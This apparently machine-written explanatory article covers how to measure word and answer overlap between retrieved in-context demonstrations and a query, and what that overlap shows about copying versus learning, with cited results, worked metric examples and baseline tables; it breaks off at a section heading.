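# Surface overlap between in-context examples and the query: how to measure it and what its correlation with accuracy shows

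## How examples are retrieved for a prompt, and the worry about copying

In-context learning means getting a language model to perform a task on a new case by putting a few solved examples of the task in the prompt. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical weights set during training. Conventional machine learning would adjust those weights to fit the new examples, but in-context learning leaves them unchanged, and the examples affect the answer only as text that comes before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the method widely known with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one solved example and 71.2% with several.

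A prompt of this kind can be very short:

> Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: A warm film with a superb cast. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:

The first two lines are demonstrations, each with an input and its answer. The third is the query, the new input the model must answer. The tester compares the model's next word with the gold answer, the one counted as correct, which here is "positive".

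### How a retriever picks demonstrations

Early work used one fixed set of demonstrations for every query, written by hand or drawn at random, but accuracy can depend heavily on which demonstrations are used. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 five random sets of demonstrations for the same sentiment task and got accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%. The alternative is to pick new demonstrations for each query. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a retriever uses the query to search a pool of solved examples and returns a handful to put in front of it. The retriever is meant to find examples that make the gold answer as probable as possible, but that answer isn't known at the time of use, so most retrievers look for examples similar to the query instead.

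BM25, a long-established ranking formula from search engines, measures similarity by weighted word matching. It ignores word order and scores a candidate demonstration *d* against a query *q* by a sum over the query's words *w*:

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ idf(*w*) × *f*(*w*, *d*) × (*k* + 1) / [*f*(*w*, *d*) + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*d*| / *L*)]

Here *f*(*w*, *d*) is the number of times the word occurs in the candidate, |*d*| is the candidate's length and *L* is the average length in the pool. The factor idf(*w*), the inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words, so a shared "rabbit" adds far more to the score than a shared "the". The constant *k* limits how much repetition adds, and *b* controls the correction for length. *Dr.ICL* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets *k* to 1.5 and *b* to 0.75. With those values, in a candidate of average length, a word that occurs once adds 1 times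 its idf, a word that occurs twice adds about 1.43 times, and further repetition never adds more than 2.5 times in total.

The other common method uses sentence embeddings. A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. KATE, the method of Liu and colleagues, encodes every input in the pool, then the query. It selects the examples whose embeddings are nearest to the query's, measured by distance or by the cosine of the angle between them, and puts them in the prompt with their answers. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, GPT-3 matched the gold answer 46% of the time with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest. On the full test set, it scored 40.0% with the 64 nearest examples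 and 28.6% with 64 random ones.

Word matching does surprisingly well compared with this more elaborate method. Luo and colleagues tested BM25, which matches words, and GTR, which compares embeddings, with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on question answering, inference and mathematics. Averaged over five datasets, both retrievers beat random demonstrations, whether the prompt contained one or several.

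Both retrievers tend to raise overlap. Each word a candidate shares with the query adds to its BM25 score, and rarer words add more, so the top-ranked inputs share many of the query's rarer words. An embedding retriever can pick a paraphrase with few words in common, but sentences about the same subject usually share names and terms, so input overlap tends to rise there too. Similar questions also often have the same or related answers. Retrieved demonstrations therefore differ from random ones in several ways at once: the subject matter, the wording, the kind of answer shown, and the chance that the gold answer is already in the prompt.

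Similarity also doesn't guarantee that a demonstration is useful. Luo and colleagues give the example of a question that asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a barn with 35 heads and 94 legs. A standard retriever may return facts about the animals, when another linear algebra problem would help. They trained a retriever on the probability that a language model gives the gold answer when a particular demonstration precedes the question. Average accuracy on three datasets rose from 49.8% with GTR to 51.1% with the trained retriever when the prompt had one demonstration, and from 54.6% to 54.8% when it had several. The small improvement suggests that similarity alone already captures much of what the trained retriever could find.

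### Four explanations for the same gain

If accuracy rises when the demonstrations resemble the query, the model may have reused an answer from a similar demonstration, or it may have worked out how inputs relate to answers and applied that to the query. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Copying to Composition* that both usually lead to the same output in ordinary tests, so a correct answer shows that the prompt helped but not how the model used it. The improvement could also come from the model learning only what an answer should look like, or from the demonstrations bringing out something it already knew from training.

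Liu and colleagues give an example from Natural Questions in which GPT-3 may well have copied from a demonstration. The query asks which garden the Mughal Gardens in India are modelled on. The retriever found a demonstration that asks almost the same question, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture", and GPT-3 correctly answered "The Persian gardens". With random demonstrations, it answered "Shalimar gardens". Possible copying is harder to spot in another example, where the query asks for the city of which Zeus was patron. GPT-3 correctly answered "Olympia", which appeared in the question of one retrieved demonstration but not in its answer. A check of only the demonstrations' answers would miss this overlap.

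An example of *applying a relation* needs an answer that the demonstrations do not supply. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) presents an invented operation, written a(?)b, whose demonstrations all follow the rule a + b + 1. For 51(?)36, the rule gives 88. Barring a coincidence, a model that answers 88 has picked up the extra 1 from the demonstrations and applied it to new numbers.

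The same prompt also illustrates *recall from training*. With few demonstrations, the model used ordinary addition, which gives 87 for the same pair, and it switched to the rule in the prompt only as the demonstrations increased. At first, then, the demonstrations cued a familiar operation. Brown and colleagues had already allowed for this by defining in-context learning to include both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising a pattern from training.

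*Learning the format and the set of possible answers* fits another of the Natural Questions cases. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 with random demonstrations answered with the Library of Congress, apparently interpreting "where" as a request for a place. The retrieved demonstrations were questions about where other things came from. One was about the name Jack Russell, and its answer was a person, the Reverend John Russell. With these demonstrations, GPT-3 gave the gold answer, Melvil Dewey. That name does not appear in the printed demonstrations, so it presumably came from training, while the demonstrations showed what kind of answer was expected. Two of the four explanations therefore seem to apply to this answer.

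Some evidence from inside models also suggests a mixture. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate groups of attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) that matter for recognising the task and for learning the mapping. The first group puts more weight on the demonstrations' labels, and the second puts more on the query.

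Copying subject matter cannot fully explain why demonstrations help, because demonstrations from a different field can help too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, retrieved demonstrations from one reasoning dataset for queries from another. With Google's Gemma 3 27B and embedding retrieval, demonstrations from a set of deductive proofs raised accuracy on a logical-deduction test by 12.3 points over a prompt without demonstrations. They attribute such gains to the model repairing the structure of its reasoning. Yet school arithmetic problems, whose content has little to do with the deduction test, raised accuracy on it by 8.3 points. Part of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any worked solution laid out step by step, and comparison with a prompt without demonstrations cannot separate this general effect from the transfer of a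 particular line of reasoning.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Researchers often call the worrying kind of success a shortcut. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, define shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. That definition covers two different things in a prompt.

One is a feature in the demonstrations that happens to predict the label. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) inserted a trigger, such as the word "movie", into the demonstrations with one label. They then added the same trigger to test inputs with a different correct label, which a model that relies on the trigger gets wrong. The accuracy of GPT2-large, a small model even then, fell from 63.5% to 22.0% on a set of film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy changed by only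 a few points when the trigger appeared in the demonstrations but not in the test inputs, so the trigger had not simply made the demonstrations less useful. The larger models in the study generally lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. All of the models, which had up to 13 billion weights, are now old and weak, but research on the topic has continued. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) examines input length as a feature of the same kind.

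The other meaning is reliance on a demonstration because it looks like the query. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey of how demonstration data affects in-context learning, Schoch and Ji (2025) call this tendency "copy bias" and list it separately from the features that a model can pick up from demonstrations. Their example is vowel counting, where a model may repeat a count from the prompt instead of counting the vowels in the new word. One similar demonstration is enough to cause copy bias, even without a regular link between a feature and a label. Overlap between demonstrations and the query therefore raises the question of whether a model is relying on them in this way.

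The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Tang and colleagues found that in a prompt of eight demonstrations, a trigger in one of them did more damage than a trigger in half. When only one demonstration contains the trigger, the trigger both predicts a label and makes that demonstration resemble the query. Song and colleagues use "overlap" in a different sense, for words shared by two parts of one input, such as a question and the passage that holds its answer, rather than words shared by a demonstration and the query.

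### The random-label result and its later history

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reported that wrong answers in demonstrations did very little harm, although they ought to do harm if models copied answers or learned relations from the demonstrations. The experiments covered six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two ways of computing the prediction, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data. Replacing every correct label with one drawn at random from the possible labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

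Other changes lowered accuracy more. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When inputs were no longer paired with labels, the demonstrations helped little or not at all. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of input, the set of labels and the format, while the ability to match inputs to labels comes from training. They also noted exceptions, including a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial news, and they did not test tasks in which the model writes a free answer.

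Later work has narrowed this result. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reanalysed the experiments and found that the insensitivity to labels did not hold in every setting. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, traced part of the variation to scale. They compared correct labels, random labels, and arbitrary symbols that consistently replaced the real labels. A model could get the symbols right only by learning the mapping from the prompt. As models and prompts grew, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat while accuracy with correct labels rose, so the gap between them widened. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with arbitrary symbols as with the real labels, which recall of a familiar task cannot explain.

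Demonstrations with random labels still show the model the whole set of valid answers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) removed that information by giving models of up to 8 billion parameters demonstrations that all had the same label, and accuracy fell to 12% or less. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words. Models of this size evidently draw their answers largely from the labels they are shown, which fits Min and colleagues' emphasis on the label set but also looks a good deal like copying.

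Results on flipped labels, where "yes" consistently stands for "no", are mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested could learn such reversals from the prompt, while *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that in-context learning without further training does badly on them. Schoch and Ji call correct labels a "debatable" quality of demonstrations, one whose importance depends on the task and its difficulty, the experimental set-up and the size of the model. One difference in set-up is whether the demonstrations are retrieved for the query. Min and colleagues drew theirs at random, so few would have resembled any given query, but random labels do hurt accuracy when the demonstrations are similar to the query.

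## Measuring how much the examples share with the query

To relate overlap to accuracy, a researcher needs to measure overlap as a number. The researcher has to decide which parts of the demonstrations and the query to compare, when two parts count as the same, and how to combine the results from several demonstrations into one score. The same prompt can score high or low depending on these decisions.

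### What to compare

The simplest measure compares the words of the demonstrations' inputs with those of the query, since both are available before the model answers. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) selects eight demonstrations per query by how much their sets of tokens overlap with the query's. But input overlap can miss what the answer requires. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, study how models turn a request into a small program, and give the example "Schedule a meeting with my manager". The demonstration closest in wording is "Schedule a meeting with Alex". The question "Who is my manager" is less similar, but it shows how to look someone up in an organisation chart, which the program also has to do.

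Target overlap counts how many of the query's target items also appear as target items in the demonstrations, so it directly measures how much of what the answer requires is present in them. Calculating it requires the gold answer. Researchers can therefore use it as a diagnostic but not as a rule for selecting demonstrations, because a retriever with the gold answer would leak information about it into the prompt. Researchers call a retriever that uses the gold answer an oracle and report its results separately. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* likewise reserves the target labels for evaluation and treats a version supplied with gold evidence as an upper bound.

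An oracle that matches demonstrations to the query's gold program does not always find the best ones. In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on questions about US geography. On one version of the test, Codex got 78.0% right when BM25 matched the words of the questions and 74.5% when BM25 matched the symbols of the gold programs. Because the gold program is not available in practice, they also had a smaller model, T5, predict the program, and then retrieved demonstrations that covered the predicted parts. This method depends on the quality of the predictions. On a test where T5 alone got nothing right, the method scored 0.3%, while a simpler version that covered the words of the query scored 35.3%.

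In classification, the only target item is the label. With two labels and eight demonstrations, at least one demonstration nearly always has the gold label, so label coverage hardly varies between queries, and the number of demonstrations with that label is more informative. Coverage matters more when there are more labels. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) sorts citations in scientific papers into six classes by their purpose. A prompt with three demonstrations leaves half of the classes without an example, so the study also reports results for a prompt with six demonstrations that cover all the classes.

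Larger structures are harder to cover than single symbols. Levy and colleagues represent each program as a tree and define a local structure as a connected piece of it. In the program for a question about the most populous state on the Mississippi, for example, the symbol for a river running through something is directly beneath the symbol for a state. The demonstrations might contain both symbols but never in that arrangement. On one version of the geography test, 24 demonstrations chosen by BM25 covered 97.2% of the gold program's symbols on average but only 69.2% of its local structures, so measuring symbols alone would overstate how much of the program the prompts covered.

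The gap between symbol coverage and structure coverage also affects accuracy. On a set of calendar requests, selecting demonstrations by predicted structure raised symbol coverage only from 93.1% to 95.0%, but it raised structure coverage from 70.0% to 86.8% and accuracy from 34.0% to 53.3%. Structures are easy to define for programs, but there is no agreed way to divide a free-text answer into parts.

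### When two items count as the same

Exact matching counts two items as the same only if they are spelled identically. It is easy to check, but it treats "gave" and "give" as different words. In one of the datasets that Qiu and colleagues use, the sentence "Camila gave a cake in a storage to Emma" has a program that begins with "give", and exact matching does not match that symbol to any word in the sentence. Lemma matching reduces each word to its dictionary form, so it would match "gave" with "give". Neither method would match "aspirin" with "acetylsalicylic acid", and lemma matching also ignores differences of tense or number that a translator may need.

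Matching n-grams (sequences of *n* words) takes some account of word order. In *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues (2022) calculate the share of the query's n-grams that a demonstration contains, for lengths from one to four, and take the geometric mean of the four shares. One of their queries is "Welche Risiken sind mit Poulvac FluFend H5N3 RG verbunden?", which asks about the risks of a vaccine. A possible demonstration asks the same question about a drug called Sebivo. Ignoring the question mark, it contains 5 of the query's 9 words, 3 of its 8 word pairs, 2 of its 7 triples and 1 of its 6 four-word sequences. The score is (5/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 × 1/6)^(1/4), or about 0.32, although more than half of the words match. Without smoothing, a demonstration that shares no four-word sequence with the query scores zero, even if it contains every word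 of the query in a different order.

Embeddings allow matches between different words. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VERB-ICL*, object that sentence embeddings mainly capture the overall meaning and often miss patterns smaller than a sentence, such as where the name of a disease begins and ends. BERTScore recall compares tokens instead. A neural network gives every token an embedding that depends on the words around it, and each token of the query is then paired with its closest match in the demonstration. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, write it as:

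recall(*x*, *z*) = Σᵢ *w*(*x*ᵢ) × maxⱼ (**x**ᵢ · **z**ⱼ)

Here **x**ᵢ and **z**ⱼ are the embeddings of the query's *i*-th token and the demonstration's *j*-th token, and their product is their cosine similarity. The weight *w* is either one divided by the number of query tokens or each token's share of the total idf. The score measures only whether the demonstration covers the query, so extra words in the demonstration don't lower it.

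Soft matching of this kind can match "boss" with "manager" when they play the same part in two requests. Its drawback for a study of copying is that it doesn't clearly show whether a word is present in the prompt. Two different drugs in similar sentences are likely to have similar embeddings, so a demonstration about warfarin could score well on a query whose answer is aspirin, even though "aspirin" appears nowhere in the prompt and the model could not have copied it.

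### How to combine several demonstrations

Suppose a task asks the model to list the drugs in a patient's notes, and the gold items for one query are metformin, aspirin, lisinopril and warfarin. The prompt has three demonstrations, whose target items are (metformin, aspirin), (aspirin, insulin) and (statin, insulin, metformin). Let *G* be the set of gold items and *D* the set of items in the demonstrations, so *D* = {metformin, aspirin, insulin, statin}.

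| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | items in both *G* and *D* ÷ items in *G* | 2/4 |
| Full-coverage indicator | 1 if *D* contains all of *G*, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Share of demonstration items that are relevant | items in both *G* and *D* ÷ items in *D* | 2/4 |
| Jaccard similarity | items in both *G* and *D* ÷ items in either | 2/6 |
| Mean coverage per demonstration | (2/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) ÷ 3 | 1/3 |
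| Highest coverage by one demonstration | largest of 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Rarity-weighted coverage | weight of the gold items in *D* ÷ weight of all items in *G* | 2/8 |

Coverage here is the fraction of gold items that appear in at least one demonstration. It ignores repetition and whether the items appear together in one demonstration or are spread over several. The highest coverage by a single demonstration captures that difference, and is more useful for detecting a demonstration that is nearly a copy of the query. In this example both values are 2/4, because the first demonstration already contains every gold item found in the other two.

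Mean coverage, by contrast, indicates how relevant a typical demonstration is, but it is a poor measure of how much of the gold list the prompt covers. If aspirin were the only gold item in each of three demonstrations, their mean coverage would be 1/4. It would also be 1/4 if the only gold item were aspirin in the first, lisinopril in the second and warfarin in the third, although the prompt would then cover three gold items instead of one.

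Irrelevant items in the prompt lower Jaccard similarity. Adding a fourth demonstration with warfarin, heparin, digoxin and furosemide would raise coverage from 2/4 to 3/4, but Jaccard similarity would stay at 1/3 (2/6 before, 3/9 after). Coverage is therefore better for checking whether the model had the chance to copy an item, while Jaccard similarity suits measuring how closely two whole answers resemble each other. The share of relevant items also depends on whether repeated mentions count. Counting every mention instead of every distinct drug would make it 4/7.

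The last row of the table gives the two missing drugs, lisinopril and warfarin, a weight of 3 each and the other two a weight of 1, as if the missing drugs were rare in the pool. Half of the answer is in the prompt by plain coverage, but only a quarter by weighted coverage. The weights usually come from idf. For translation, *In-context Learning as Maintaining Coherency* (2023) similarly weights the words that a set of demonstrations shares with the query by their BM25 scores. But Bai and colleagues found that idf weights had minimal impact on accuracy when they used token embeddings to select demonstrations.

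When matches are a matter of degree, there is no simple union to take. Gupta and colleagues give each item of the query the best match it has in any demonstration and then add up the results:

set coverage(*x*, *Z*) = Σₛ max over *z* in *Z* of *c*(*s*, *z*)

In this formula, *Z* is the set of demonstrations, *s* is one item of the query, and *c*(*s*, *z*) is how well demonstration *z* covers that item. If *c* can only be 0 or 1, the sum is the number of query items that appear in at least one demonstration. With token embeddings, the formula becomes a set-level version of BERTScore recall. BM25 and the cosine between sentence embeddings also fit the formula, with words and embedding dimensions, respectively, as the items.

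Measuring overlap for the whole set reveals redundancy that ranking demonstrations individually misses. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the query is "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". Ranking by similarity returns two slightly different wordings of a request for a meeting with Jim tomorrow, and neither shows how to find a manager. The set-level method replaces one of them with a less similar request that mentions Doug and his boss. At each step, it adds the demonstration that most increases total coverage, and it starts a new round when no remaining demonstration would increase it.

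Agrawal and colleagues describe the same fault in BM25. For the query about the vaccine, the top results all repeat its rare name, so the prompt covers little of the rest of the query. To correct this, they multiply the weight of each n-gram by 0.1 once a selected demonstration contains it, and two demonstrations are then enough to cover every word. With 16 demonstrations, this raised average translation quality only from 29.7 to 30.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference.

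The effect was much larger where the query combined parts that no single demonstration contained. On such calendar requests, Gupta and colleagues report that Codex got 11.9% right when demonstrations were chosen by nearest sentence embeddings, 31.5% with BERTScore recall applied to each demonstration separately, and 61.2% with the set-level version. In sentiment classification, the set-level version lowered the accuracy of GPT-Neo, a small model, from 90.9% to 61.5%. A film review has no separate parts for different demonstrations to illustrate, and the method gives up relevant demonstrations to cover leftover words.

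These models are several generations old, but Bai and colleagues still use the method as their default retriever with GPT-4o-mini and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When they added it to three other ways of choosing which examples to label, average accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose by 0.6 to 2.5 points at both pool sizes they tabulated. However, one geography score fell by 10 points, so the benefit does not hold for every dataset.

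### Separating coverage from success

A low score may mean that the demonstrations lacked something the model needed, or that the model failed to use what was there. To separate these two causes, Qiu and colleagues count a query as covered only if the demonstrations and the query together contain every token of the gold program. Their coverage is the fraction of queries that meet this condition, and their precision is the accuracy on those queries alone. Precision sometimes also means the share of relevant items, which is a different quantity.

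The clearest results are for Google's PaLM 540B on calendar requests that also need the organisation chart. The pool held at most 32 examples of such requests.

| How the retriever picks demonstrations | Coverage | Accuracy on covered queries | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the query (BERT) | 7.3% | 18.3% | 1.4% |
| Words of the query (BM25) | 57.7% | 16.3% | 9.5% |
| Tokens of the gold program (BM25 oracle) | 100.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
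| Structures of the gold program (target overlap oracle) | 99.7% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy equals coverage times the accuracy on covered queries, plus the uncovered share times the accuracy on uncovered queries. For BM25 on the query, the first term is 0.577 × 16.3%, or 9.4%, which is nearly all of the 9.5% overall accuracy. PaLM therefore almost never produced a correct program when a token was missing. BM25's advantage over BERT also comes entirely from coverage, since its accuracy on covered queries was slightly lower. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to BM25 favouring rare symbols.

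The two oracles, however, differ in accuracy by more than 13 points even though both cover nearly every query. The more accurate one ranks demonstrations by Jaccard similarity between pairs of connected symbols in the programs, so it finds demonstrations that show how the tokens fit together. Even with that oracle, PaLM failed on more than half of the queries that had every token available.

Accuracy on covered queries is hard to compare between retrievers, because each retriever covers a different set of queries. BERT reaches 18.3% on the queries it covers and BM25 reaches 16.3%, but the 7.3% of queries that BERT covers may well be unusually easy or short. A fair comparison would use only the queries that both retrievers cover.

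Missing tokens do not always lower accuracy. On the artificial sentences about people such as Camila, in a version that tests new grammatical combinations, examples chosen with BERT covered 67.0% of queries. Accuracy was 65.3% on those queries and 65.0% overall, which implies practically the same accuracy, about 64%, on the uncovered ones. Many of the symbols in these programs are ordinary English words, and a model can probably work out "give" from "gave" without seeing it in a demonstration. Coverage is informative only when the model could not easily supply the missing items itself.

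### Coverage, relevance and length

In *Retrieving Examples from Memory for Retrieval Augmented Neural Machine Translation*, Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2024) define three measures for examples retrieved from a translation memory, which is a collection of earlier sentences with their translations. Coverage is the share of the query's tokens that the retrieved examples contain. Relevance is the share of an example's tokens that contribute to this coverage, averaged over the examples. Length is the average number of tokens per example. In the drug example, relevance would be the mean of 2/2, 1/2 and 1/3, or about 0.61.

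Coverage has several definitions. One counts each of the query's tokens at most once, so repetition doesn't raise the score. *SCOI* (2024), a method for selecting translation examples, divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the query, counting repeated words separately. It alternates between this word coverage and a measure of shared syntax, because neither is sufficient alone.

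Reporting all three measures matters because a retriever can raise coverage just by returning longer examples. Bouthors and colleagues compared two ways of ranking examples. The first, based on edit distance, counts the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn an example into the query, divides that count by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracts the result from 1. The Sebivo question needs four edits to become the nine-word vaccine question, so its similarity is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. The second barely penalizes deletions, so extra words in an example hardly lower its score. For queries with only moderately similar examples available, the second method raised coverage from 58.2% to 63.8%, but relevance fell from 44.7% to 39.8% and the average length rose from 16.4 to 24.8 tokens.

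*Optimizing example selection for retrieval-augmented machine translation with translation memories* (2024) gives an extreme case. The French query is about a cat sitting on the green carpet of the living room. One example mentions a cat and another a carpet, but the only sentence in the collection with "green" is more than thirty words long and is about resting beside a mossy rock after a day's walk. A retriever that gives most weight to coverage adds this sentence just for that one word.

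### Topics and clusters

Two recent measures use broader units than words. In *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025) build a list of topics from the pool and use GPT-4o to identify the main topics of each example. They then train a small network to predict topics from an embedding, which gives every topic a score between 0 and 1 for the query and for each demonstration. Topic coverage is the number of the query's top 20 topics that the demonstrations cover. Topic redundancy is the share of a demonstration's topics that earlier demonstrations cover. If we treat drugs as topics, the third demonstration in the example above has a redundancy of 2/3, because two of its three drugs, insulin and metformin, have appeared before.

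For each topic, the TopicK retriever multiplies the query's score by the demonstration's and divides the product by how well the model already does on that topic without demonstrations. It then adds up the results. The division gives more weight to topics on which the model is weak. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on medical exam questions was 61.6% with BM25, 67.9% with nearest embeddings, 68.9% with the set-level method of Gupta and colleagues and 70.2% with TopicK. TopicK also had the highest topic coverage and the lowest redundancy, but this is weaker evidence for it, because it selects demonstrations to do well on those measures.

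In one TopicK example, a multiple-choice question asks for the name of organisms that eat mainly plants, and the gold answer is "herbivore". TopicK first retrieves a question about carnivores, then one that begins with the word "Herbivores" and has "plants" as its answer. The second demonstration covers a missing topic, but it also states the fact that the query asks for, with the question and answer reversed. The model became more confident in the correct answer after each demonstration. Topic coverage alone cannot show whether a demonstration helps by covering a relevant subject or by giving the model an answer to copy, so a researcher would need to check separately whether the gold answer appears anywhere in the demonstrations, including their inputs.

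Other work uses "coverage" for the variety within a set of demonstrations. *UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the examples in the pool into clusters by their inputs. A set's score is the number of clusters it contains plus an estimate of how many more would turn up in further draws. The estimate comes from the Good–Turing method, which ecologists use for unseen species. If ten demonstrations contain six clusters once and two clusters twice, they contain eight clusters in all. In its simplest form, the method gives an estimate of 6 − 2 = 4 new clusters from ten more draws, for a total score of 12. Adding this score to existing selection methods raised accuracy by up to about 6 points on tests of classifying users' requests by intent. However, the score does not involve the query, so it can be high even when the demonstrations and the query have nothing in common.

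### What can distort an overlap score

*Stop words*, such as "the" and "of", create overlap between almost any two sentences. "What is the capital of the state of Ohio?" has seven distinct words, and "What is the colour of the sky?" contains four of them, so coverage is 4/7. Without "what", "is", "the" and "of", coverage is 0/3. To detect the problem, a researcher can list the words that add most to the scores, or score the same queries against random demonstrations. If random demonstrations score nearly as high as retrieved ones, common words are probably responsible. Weighting words by idf or leaving out frequent words usually solves the problem. Bouthors and colleagues note that retrieval systems typically leave out frequent words when they build an index. However, a fixed list of stop words can remove an important word, such as "not" in a film review.

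*Tokenisation* can make different words appear to overlap. A language model's tokeniser may split the drug names "lisinopril" and "enalapril" so that both contain the piece "pril", and the two drugs then match in part. Calculating the score once on tokens and once on whole words shows how much this matters. Brackets, variables and connecting words can similarly create overlap between programs. Qiu and colleagues print the program for the sentence about Camila in two formats. One repeats "AND" and numbered variables such as "x_1", which many other programs would share, while the other has neither. The same demonstrations would therefore have different overlap scores in the two formats. Accuracy also differed between the formats, so overlap scores should be compared only within one format.

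*Near-duplicates* are examples in the pool that differ from the query by a word or a number. They produce very high coverage, and a few of them can dominate a comparison between high-overlap and low-overlap queries. They can be detected from the highest similarity between the query and any single demonstration, but an average over the prompt may hide them. Levy and colleagues replace names and numbers in programs with placeholders, so that programs with the same template become identical. After choosing an example, they remove all others with the same template from the pool.

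To measure overlap across a whole dataset, Bouthors and colleagues link every pair of sentences with an edit similarity above 0.4 and count the separate groups. With *C* groups among *N* sentences, they define density as 1 − (*C* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is 0 when no sentences are linked and 1 when all of them are in one group. Density was 96.9% for a collection of medical texts and 11.6% for news commentary. A threshold of 0.4 links sentences that are only loosely similar, so a search for near-duplicates should use a much higher one. Repeating the analysis without the queries that have near-duplicates among the examples shows how much the result depended on them.

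*Answer length* affects both the score and the difficulty of the query. If each gold item had a 90% chance of appearing in the demonstrations, independently of the others, an answer with one item would be fully covered 90% of the time, one with ten items 35% of the time, and one with twenty items 12% of the time. Long answers also give the model more chances to make a mistake, so full coverage would correlate with accuracy even if the demonstrations had no effect. Totals have the opposite bias. The version of BERTScore recall that Bai and colleagues use adds up the matches without dividing by the number of tokens. This doesn't affect the ranking of demonstrations for one query, but it gives longer queries higher scores.

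Plotting the overlap score against the number of gold items reveals either problem, and comparing only queries with equally long answers removes most of the problem. Prompt length needs the same check, because a longer prompt covers more items. Qiu and colleagues filled each prompt with demonstrations up to 1,920 tokens, so the number of demonstrations varied from query to query. For the calendar requests, prompts had an average of about 23 demonstrations with BM25 or BERT, with a standard deviation of about 6.

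## How much copying could explain, and how much takes place

An overlap score describes what was available in the prompt, which the model may not use. A study of copying therefore needs to count both how often the gold answer appears in a demonstration (the opportunity to copy) and how often the model's output matches a demonstration's answer (the behaviour). A researcher can calculate the opportunity before running any model, because it depends only on the pool, the retriever and the gold answers. Measuring the behaviour requires the model's outputs but not the gold answers.

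Suppose a model answers 100 questions with short free-text answers and gets 50 of them right:

| | Output matches a demonstration's answer | Output matches none |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer in the prompt (30 queries) | 24 right, 4 wrong | 2 wrong |
| Gold answer not in the prompt (70 queries) | 12 wrong | 26 right, 32 wrong |

The opportunity here is 30% and the match rate is 40%. A right answer matches a demonstration whenever the gold answer is in the prompt, even if the model worked it out independently. If the gold answer is absent, any output that matches a demonstration is wrong. Copying can therefore explain at most 24 of the 50 right answers, and 16 of the 50 errors reproduce an answer from the prompt.

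### Baselines for both counts

Some matches arise by chance. For a task with fixed labels, the expected rate is each label's share of the gold answers times its share of the demonstrations, summed over all labels. With two equally common labels, the rate is 50%. If 70% of both the gold answers and the demonstrations have the label "not offensive", the rate is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

Majority-vote accuracy is how often the most common answer among the demonstrations is the gold answer. It is the accuracy of a program that uses the query only to retrieve demonstrations, then predicts their most common answer. The measure suits tasks with few labels, where nearly every prompt contains the gold label. With free-text answers, it understates how often a model could copy the gold answer, because a gold answer that appears in only one of five demonstrations can lose the vote.

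A nearest-neighbour classifier returns the answer of the most similar example, or the most common answer among several similar examples. Its accuracy is what systematic copying would achieve without a language model.

The model's match rate can be compared with that of a perfect model, which would match the demonstrations as often as the gold answers do. In the example that is 30%, so a rate of 40% may indicate copying. A second check is to pair each output with the demonstrations retrieved for a different query and count the matches again. If 15 of the 100 outputs still match, common answers such as "India" or "2018" probably account for about 15 of the original 40 matches. The other 25 are specific to the query's own prompt, but some of them are correct answers that match because similar questions often have the same answer.

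### When the gold answer is in the prompt

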